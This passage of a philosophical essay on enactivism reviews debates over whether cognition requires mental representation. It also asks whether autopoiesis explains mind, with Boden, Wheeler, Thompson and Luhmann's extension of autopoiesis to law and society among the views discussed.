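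This is a fair defence of what he set out to show, but it does not address the hardest part of the problem. Two passengers on the same train can see the same signs and get off at different stops, so the difference must come from what each wants and has learned. The cathedral also affects what Benedetta does while it is still absent. A cognitivist can grant that the signs save her a great deal of remembering and still ask what makes her choose the right ones.

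Facchin has many other examples. Bartenders line up different glasses to keep track of the order of drinks. Some wasps leave chemical marks in places they have already searched, so they don't need to remember them. Robots with no memory store have learned to solve mazes by using their position relative to the walls to preserve the information they needed. Facchin also cites a neural network that learned to tell the sonar echoes of mines from those of rocks, although no single feature distinguishes them. The network had no hidden layer between input and output, and hidden layers are where philosophers usually look for representations.

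His answer to the macaque case is that a macaque might avoid a rival because of what it can see at the time, along with associations it has learned. Close allies tend to stay near each other, and dominant animals often give signals so clear that untrained human observers can read them. Researchers could test this by checking whether a macaque still avoids the rival when the powerful female is out of sight and there are no other signs of the alliance. If it does, the learned association must explain the avoidance, and the two sides will disagree about whether such an association is a representation.

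However, Clark and Toribio are challenging the sweeping claim that no cognition involves representation, so they need only a few cases in which the environment is uninformative. Dreaming seems to be one, as does remembering an event without any prompt. Facchin sets such cases aside as exceptional, but their number matters only to someone who claims that most cognition needs representations.

Facchin also argues that cognitivists have already conceded the challenge. They think vision is representation-hungry, because a ball and another twice as large and twice as far away cast the same image on the retina. Yet Clark and Toribio grant that robots can coordinate seeing and moving without representations. If so, Facchin says, enactivists have been solving representation-hungry problems all along. His argument applies to cognitivists who treat all perception as representation-hungry, but they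 can reply that Clark and Toribio conceded this only for simple robots and insects, and that human vision is different.

### From the body to abstract concepts

*The Embodied Mind* sketches how abstract thought might grow out of bodily activity. It draws on the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who argued that we understand abstract matters through patterns learned from moving about and handling things. Going in and out of rooms, for example, teaches us the pattern of a container, with an inside, a boundary and an outside. We then extend it by metaphor, so that things come "into" view, people get "into" relationships and a set "contains" its members.

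This account may well explain why some abstract concepts have the structure they do, but not what happens when someone uses one to reason about something absent. A cognitivist can also accept the whole account by treating the container pattern as a representation that we acquire through the body.

*Linguistic Bodies* (2018), by Di Paolo, Elena Cuffari and De Jaegher, starts from participatory sense-making, in which people's interaction can take a course that none of them intended, as when two people in a corridor keep stepping the same way. The book describes a series of such tensions, each of which people resolve by developing a more complex way of acting together. They eventually develop dialogue, and then direct at themselves the kinds of utterance they first used with others. Thinking about something absent could then be a skill we learn in conversation and later exercise alone. Degenaar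 and Myin briefly make a similar suggestion, that sophisticated thought may involve only public symbols, which people learn to do without once they have the skill.

Facchin counts the book among the attempts that have failed to convince cognitivists. They can say that a person thinking silently must have retained something from those conversations, and ask what it is. The account also applies only to creatures with language, so it cannot explain what the macaques do.

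### Can a brain state have content?

Some enactivists try to avoid the challenge by arguing that brain states cannot have content of their own. Steiner's *Enacting anti-representationalism* (2014) describes how Maturana and Varela made this argument in *The Tree of Knowledge* (1987). An observer can see both an animal's nervous system and its surroundings, and so can describe the animal as if it acted on representations. Maturana and Varela thought such descriptions "good only for the purpose of communication among ourselves as observers", because the nervous system itself does not work that way.

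Maturana and Varela were right that an observer's description of a system need not reveal its mechanism, but sometimes it does. A delivery robot steers by its floor plan, even though only an observer can compare the plan with the building. Whether brains contain anything similar depends on how they work, and cannot be settled by pointing out that the description is an observer's.

The radical enactivists Hutto and Myin argue more precisely that, without language, nature provides only "information" in the sense of reliable correlation, as the number of rings in a tree trunk correlates with the tree's age. The rings do not represent the age, correctly or incorrectly, so they have no content. Hutto and Myin contend that nobody has shown how content could arise naturally from correlation, so scientists should not attribute content to minds that lack language.

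The usual reply appeals to evolution. If a frog's visual system evolved to detect flies, the frog makes a mistake when it responds to a pellet. Hutto and Myin accept that evolution can direct an organism's responses at particular things, but deny that this gives it states that are true or false. They have identified a real gap in the theory of representation, but cognitive scientists can keep using representations in their explanations while philosophers try to close it, much as biologists used the concept of genes before anyone knew what genes were made of.

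Hutto and Myin do allow content in minds that language and culture have shaped. Steiner points out that this may undermine their position on human beings. If people learn even to perceive and reach for things within a culture, very little human cognition will be free of content.

Steiner rejects representation but finds enactivists divided about it. Some deny that representations with natural content exist, others carry on their research without using the term, and others keep some representations. *The Embodied Mind* says in one place that representations "no longer play a central role", which implies that they still play some role. Thompson has expressed sympathy for a theory of imagery that includes representations. Steiner suggests that some enactivists may keep the vocabulary, for example to explain anticipation, because they do not yet have adequate concepts to replace it, which comes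 close to admitting that the case against representation is unfinished.

Adrián Palacios, Varela's co-author on *Ways of coloring*, later proposed bringing representation back in a weak form. *Missing Colors* (2017), which he wrote with Escobar and Céspedes, defends an enactivist theory of vision but finds that it still lacks a framework for addressing how an animal can misrepresent a colour and whether different animals' colour experiences can be compared. According to *Back to representationalism* (2017), a commentary on the article, their weak representations need not be states of the brain alone and can include bodily factors. The problem of misrepresentation is a good reason for the proposal, because an animal can see a colour wrongly and come to no harm. To call that a mistake, an enactivist needs a standard of accuracy as well as the standard of whether the animal can carry on living.

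## Extending autopoiesis to cognition and to society

Enactivists who judge an animal by whether it can stay alive take that standard from the cell. Varela had two concepts for extending it, autopoiesis and autonomy. An autopoietic system makes its own material parts and boundary, whereas an autonomous system needs only processes that depend on one another and set it apart as a unit. Critics have asked which of these properties a mind needs and which a society has.

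### Is metabolism a kind of knowing?

In *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1998), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden compared autopoiesis with metabolism in the biologist's sense, in which an organism budgets energy to build and maintain its body and to power its behaviour. She found the two ideas close but not identical. A frozen spore's metabolism may stop for a time, and we do not call the spore dead if its metabolism could start again. Maturana and Varela do not allow such a pause, because for them a cell that stops producing itself no longer exists as a unit.

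If autopoiesis is this close to metabolism, the slogan "living is cognition" means that metabolism is a cognitive process. Boden thought this unnecessary and confusing, since biologists can say that different organisms have evolved to fit different surroundings without saying that an oak tree knows anything. She also noticed an imbalance in Maturana's vocabulary. In 1959 he had helped discover "fly-detectors" in the frog's retina, cells that most neuroscientists would describe as carrying information. He later refused to describe neurons this way, yet credited every living thing with cognition. In *Autopoiesis and Life* (2000), Boden again concluded that life does not imply cognition.

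This dispute is partly about the word "cognition", which is useful only if it picks out something that "metabolism" leaves out. In *Autopoiesis With or Without Cognition* (2004), the philosopher Michel Bitbol and the chemist Pier Luigi Luisi tried to separate autopoiesis from cognition. They compared a microorganism with a vesicle, a tiny closed membrane, that takes up a precursor molecule and turns it into more membrane. The vesicle produces itself, but they denied that it reaches even the lowest level of cognition, which for a cell is metabolism. An organism reaches a higher level when it changes its metabolism to deal with an unfamiliar molecule. On their account, all living things are cognitive, but some autopoietic systems, such as the vesicle, are not. Boden could agree about the vesicle and still object that they, too, call metabolism cognition.

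### Survival, and doing better or worse

In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), Di Paolo identified more specifically what was missing. Self-production alone gives a cell only one standard, which it either meets or fails. Suppose a cell can live at any temperature between 10 and 40 degrees. At 39 degrees and rising, it is still producing itself, just as it was at 25, so by that standard nothing has gone wrong yet.

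An adaptive cell would respond before it reached 40. In Di Paolo's definition, an adaptive system near the limits of its survival distinguishes changes that bring it closer to those limits from changes that take it further away, and acts to reverse the dangerous ones. This makes some living states better than others.

Schlicht and Starzak (2019), in *Prospects of enactivist approaches to intentionality and cognition*, describe how the bacterium *E. coli* does something of this kind. One mechanism registers present conditions, and another keeps a record of conditions a few moments earlier. The bacterium swims on or tumbles depending on how the two compare.

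Adaptivity gives enactivists a better answer to Boden, because sense-making now involves regulation that a cell could lack while still producing itself. But if adaptivity explains why some conditions are better or worse for an organism, it is less clear what autopoiesis contributes.

### Wheeler's dilemma

The philosopher Michael Wheeler (2011), in *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?*, turned this problem into a dilemma for Thompson. In *Mind in Life*, Thompson defines cognition as sense-making, which requires autonomy and adaptivity, and defines life as autopoiesis plus cognition. Whether something could be cognitive without being alive therefore depends on whether it could be autonomous without autopoiesis. Wheeler finds passages in the book that support each answer, and thinks both answers create problems for Thompson.

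If autonomy does not require autopoiesis, cognition needs only adaptive autonomy, and autopoiesis does nothing to explain it. Wheeler asks us to imagine organisms whose building blocks are autonomous but not autopoietic. These organisms could still maintain and regulate themselves and make sense of their surroundings. A robot organised in the same way would be cognitive without being alive. Life would then result from adding autopoiesis to cognition, although the title *Mind in Life* suggests that mind develops out of life.

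The robot also raises a puzzle about purpose. Thompson follows Di Paolo in holding that autopoiesis makes a system's purposes its own, rather than merely ascribed by an observer. The robot would therefore make sense of its world without having any purposes of its own. Thompson could avoid this by saying that autonomy is enough for purpose, but autopoiesis would then play an even smaller role in his account.

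If autonomy does require autopoiesis, then life and cognition are both adaptive autopoiesis, so they are the same thing. Wheeler had taken the continuity of life and mind to mean that living things have properties that are not yet mental, and that in some of them these properties develop into minds. This is impossible if the simplest cell already has a mind of sorts. He complains that such a view hides the problem of how minds began instead of solving it.

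Thompson replied, much as he did to Dennett, that Wheeler had overemphasized the cell's material boundary, and that what matters is the network of processes. A molecule that drifts in through the membrane is inside the cell, but it becomes part of the autopoietic system only if it joins those processes.

He also distinguished two questions that Wheeler had treated as one. An autonomous system need not itself be autopoietic, and a nervous system is not. But a nervous system does have autopoietic parts, namely its cells. Could anything be autonomous without such parts? Thompson admitted that he was unsure. A robot might manage it through a closed loop of sensing and moving, if it

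- kept itself in existence under conditions that tend to destroy it;
- actively regulated its dealings with its surroundings; and
- generated its own standards for how those dealings should go.

He wrote that no robot in 2011 met these conditions, and he found it hard to see how one could without something like a metabolism. That metabolism would not need to use the chemistry of cells on Earth.

This reply accommodates the nervous system, but it does not show that autopoiesis explains cognition. A feature can be present in every known case without explaining anything, as with the fact that every known brain evolved on Earth. Thompson has a better argument, taken from the philosopher Hans Jonas, that something that must constantly rebuild itself to exist has a stake in what happens to it. However, this may show only that a mind needs a precarious existence. The imaginary Turing machine that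 calculates where to find its own fuel would also have something to lose, even though it does not make its own parts.

Thompson was willing to "bite the bullet" and accept the charge that he had made life and mind the same, though he remained unsure whether autonomy requires autopoiesis. He added that he would now say instead that living is sense-making and cognition is *a kind of* sense-making. He would reserve "cognition" for being directed at objects, as when someone sees a cup as having a far side, remembers it or thinks about it. A bacterium makes sense of sugar but is not cognitive in this way. A soap bubble does not make sense of anything, because it does not regulate its interactions with its surroundings according to any standard.

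This gives Boden much of what she wanted. It also withdraws the last step of Thompson's earlier argument, that sense-making is cognition, at least in the stricter sense of the word. Thompson says he would change the wording for clarity, not to mark a clean break in nature. But someone must still explain how a cell's sense-making developed into the kind that involves objects, which is close to the problem Wheeler accused him of hiding. Thompson suggests that complex forms of sense-making transform the simpler ones as they evolve, much as human culture affects nearly every aspect of our metabolism. This describes how the simple and complex forms relate once both exist, but not how the complex ones arose.

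### A circle has no direction

Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, attack an earlier step in the argument, from closure to a meaningful world. They draw on Maturana, who agreed with enactivists about closure but drew a very different conclusion from it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Sensing affects movement and movement affects sensing, so the loop between them has no starting point or end.
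2. The surroundings are a link in this loop, because movement affects sensing through them.
3. Nothing in the loop itself singles out this link as the one at which the others are directed.
4. Closure therefore cannot explain why an organism is directed at its world.

They compare the loop to a circle, which, unlike an arrow, does not point anywhere. Maturana even said that a living system, being closed, cannot distinguish inside from outside, and that an observer draws this distinction.

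Enactivists add that an organism responds to some features of its surroundings and not others. Villalobos and Ward reply that a candle flame does too. It depends on oxygen but not nitrogen, and it changes the air around it, yet nobody thinks it seeks or values oxygen. If neither closure nor selective response produces purpose by itself, enactivists must explain why the two would do so together.

This is a serious objection to Varela's account, because he tried to derive significance from the circular logic of self-production. It is less damaging to Di Paolo's account, since Villalobos and Ward mention adaptivity but do not examine it. A flame that runs short of oxygen shrinks, whereas *E. coli* changes direction when sugar runs low. Thompson thinks this difference is essential. An organism and its surroundings influence each other, but the organism typically adjusts the interaction to its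 own ends, as a bird does when it glides on the wind.

Thompson had his own doubts about how much Varela credited to the organism. When they were writing *The Embodied Mind*, Varela would write that the organism enacts its world, and Thompson would change it to say that the structural coupling of organism and environment brings the world forth. Varela was happy with the changes, but Thompson later admitted that they had not settled how much the organism and the environment each contribute.

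Adaptivity may not fully answer Villalobos and Ward either. An engineer could describe the bacterium as a mechanism that keeps certain quantities within limits, as a thermostat does. Enactivists say survival is a standard for the bacterium itself, but their critics can reply that it is only our standard for judging the bacterium. The bacterium would behave the same way whichever side was right.

### What do nervous systems add?

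If bacteria can make sense of their surroundings without a nervous system, enactivists need to explain what a nervous system contributes. Schlicht and Starzak raise this problem even though they see promise in the enactivist account of how directedness arises in living things. They point out that enactivists who deny that brains produce representations also have to say what brains do instead.

Thompson answers in *Mind in Life* that a nervous system connects sensors and muscles in distant parts of the body, which gives the animal a "sensorimotor self" as well as a metabolic one. This explains how a large animal can act as a unit. But a bacterium also links sensing with moving, so we still need to know what an animal with neurons can do that a bacterium cannot, and how the neurons make it possible.

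Schlicht and Starzak favour a definition proposed by Alvaro Moreno and colleagues (1997), on which cognition identifies and improves the conditions that metabolism needs. Metabolism alone could then give an organism a basic directedness at its surroundings that would not count as cognition. This would meet Boden's objection and keep cognitive science separate from general biology. Moreno and his colleagues meant the definition to support a special role for nervous systems, but the memory of *E. coli* also fits it, so the special role of brains must lie elsewhere. Schlicht and Starzak add that even if bacteria manage without representations, it does not follow that more complex animals do.

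### Why Varela left societies out

Some writers have applied autopoiesis to firms and other human institutions. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy*, Varela called this a category mistake that confuses autopoiesis with autonomy. His objection, which he repeated in 1981, centred on the production of components (Whitaker 1995, *The Observer #10*). If people are the components of a society, an autopoietic society would have to produce people. A company hires and trains accountants, but it does not make them the way a cell makes its enzymes. Varela also thought an autopoietic system must produce a boundary in the space its components occupy, as a cell produces its membrane, and a list of employees is not such a boundary. He was still willing to call social systems autonomous, because their processes can depend on one another and mark them off as units.

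Boden reads the definition of autopoiesis more liberally. It refers only to "the space in which they [the components] exist", so she thinks it can apply to businesses and whole societies. On her reading, Maturana and Varela require *physical* space only for life, so a society could be autopoietic without being alive. The wording allows this, so Varela's case against extending autopoiesis to societies is stronger if it rests on production, since even on Boden's reading the components must produce one another.

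The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that social systems meet this requirement because their components are communications, not people. One communication leads to another, as a question leads to an answer, and the system continues even when its participants change. John Bednarz defended this view in 1988. He argued that Varela's objection confuses two domains, because human reproduction is a matter for biology and a social system needs to produce only social components.

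Luhmann applied autopoiesis to law. Courts decide cases by referring to statutes and earlier rulings, and their own rulings guide later ones. He called law closed in its norms but open to facts. For example, a doctor can tell a court what caused an injury, but only the law can determine who is liable for it.

Whitaker criticises Luhmann's definition of communication as vague and circular, because it lists communication as one of its own components. He also finds it incompatible with Maturana and Varela's account of language, in which organisms orient one another's behaviour. Maturana wrote that "the individual is the center and motor of social phenomena", and he worried about workers who must accept any terms offered in order to survive. That concern is harder to express in a theory like Luhmann's, which doesn't count people among society's components.

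Luhmann avoids Varela's objection about people, but it is doubtful that communications produce one another. An invoice does not bring about a payment unless someone reads it and pays. A follower of Luhmann can reply that a cell also depends on things it does not make, such as nutrients, and that only the invoice makes the transfer of money count as *payment*. This is a good argument that communications depend on one another for their meaning, but Varela already called a closed network of that kind "autonomous". The argument does not show that invoices make payments the way enzymes make the molecules of a membrane. The debate continued long after Varela's death. *The Autopoiesis of Social Systems and its Criticisms*, by Hugo Cadenas and Marcelo Arnold (*Constructivist Foundations*, 2015), covers objections from Maturana and Varela as well as from sociologists.

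De Jaegher and Di Paolo built on Varela's distinction in *Participatory Sense-Making* (2007). They treat social interaction as a coupling between at least two autonomous agents that becomes autonomous itself. The agents must remain autonomous too, so a guard simply dragging a prisoner down a corridor does not count as a social interaction. Their theory keeps people at the centre of social life, as Maturana wanted, and does not require interactions to produce people. But it suits meetings between particular people better than institutions. A legal system outlives everyone who takes part in it, and Luhmann says more about how that is possible.

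### From societies back to minds

Varela's reason for excluding societies also applies to the nervous system. Neural activity leads to more neural activity, but it does not make neurons the way a cell makes its enzymes. Thompson therefore lists nervous systems with insect colonies and primate bands as autonomous but not autopoietic. Varela was consistent here, since he introduced the wider notion of autonomy partly to cover the brain. But because nervous systems, like societies, share only autonomy with the cell, enactivists cannot argue directly from the self-production of cells to minds.

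Honeybee colonies are an awkward case for anyone who thinks that adaptive autonomy is enough for cognition. Bees cool an overheating hive by fanning their wings, so the colony corrects changes that threaten its survival. If the colony is also autonomous, it seems to be a cognitive system in its own right. Some enactivists may accept this conclusion. Those who reject it cannot distinguish brains from colonies by saying that brains depend on autopoietic cells, because colonies do too.

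They could reply instead that a mind belongs to a whole animal and not to its brain. An animal's cells depend on its survival much more than employees depend on their company's, since an employee, unlike a neuron, can leave and go on living. Bees are a harder case because a worker bee does not survive long alone.

This reply fits the enactivist view that whole organisms are directed at the world, but it depends on whether a multicellular animal is itself autopoietic or only made of cells that are, which Thompson leaves open. Wheeler suggests on his behalf that an animal could inherit its purposiveness from its cells. But a society could then inherit purposiveness from its members in the same way, so this suggestion does not explain why an animal has a mind and a society does not.
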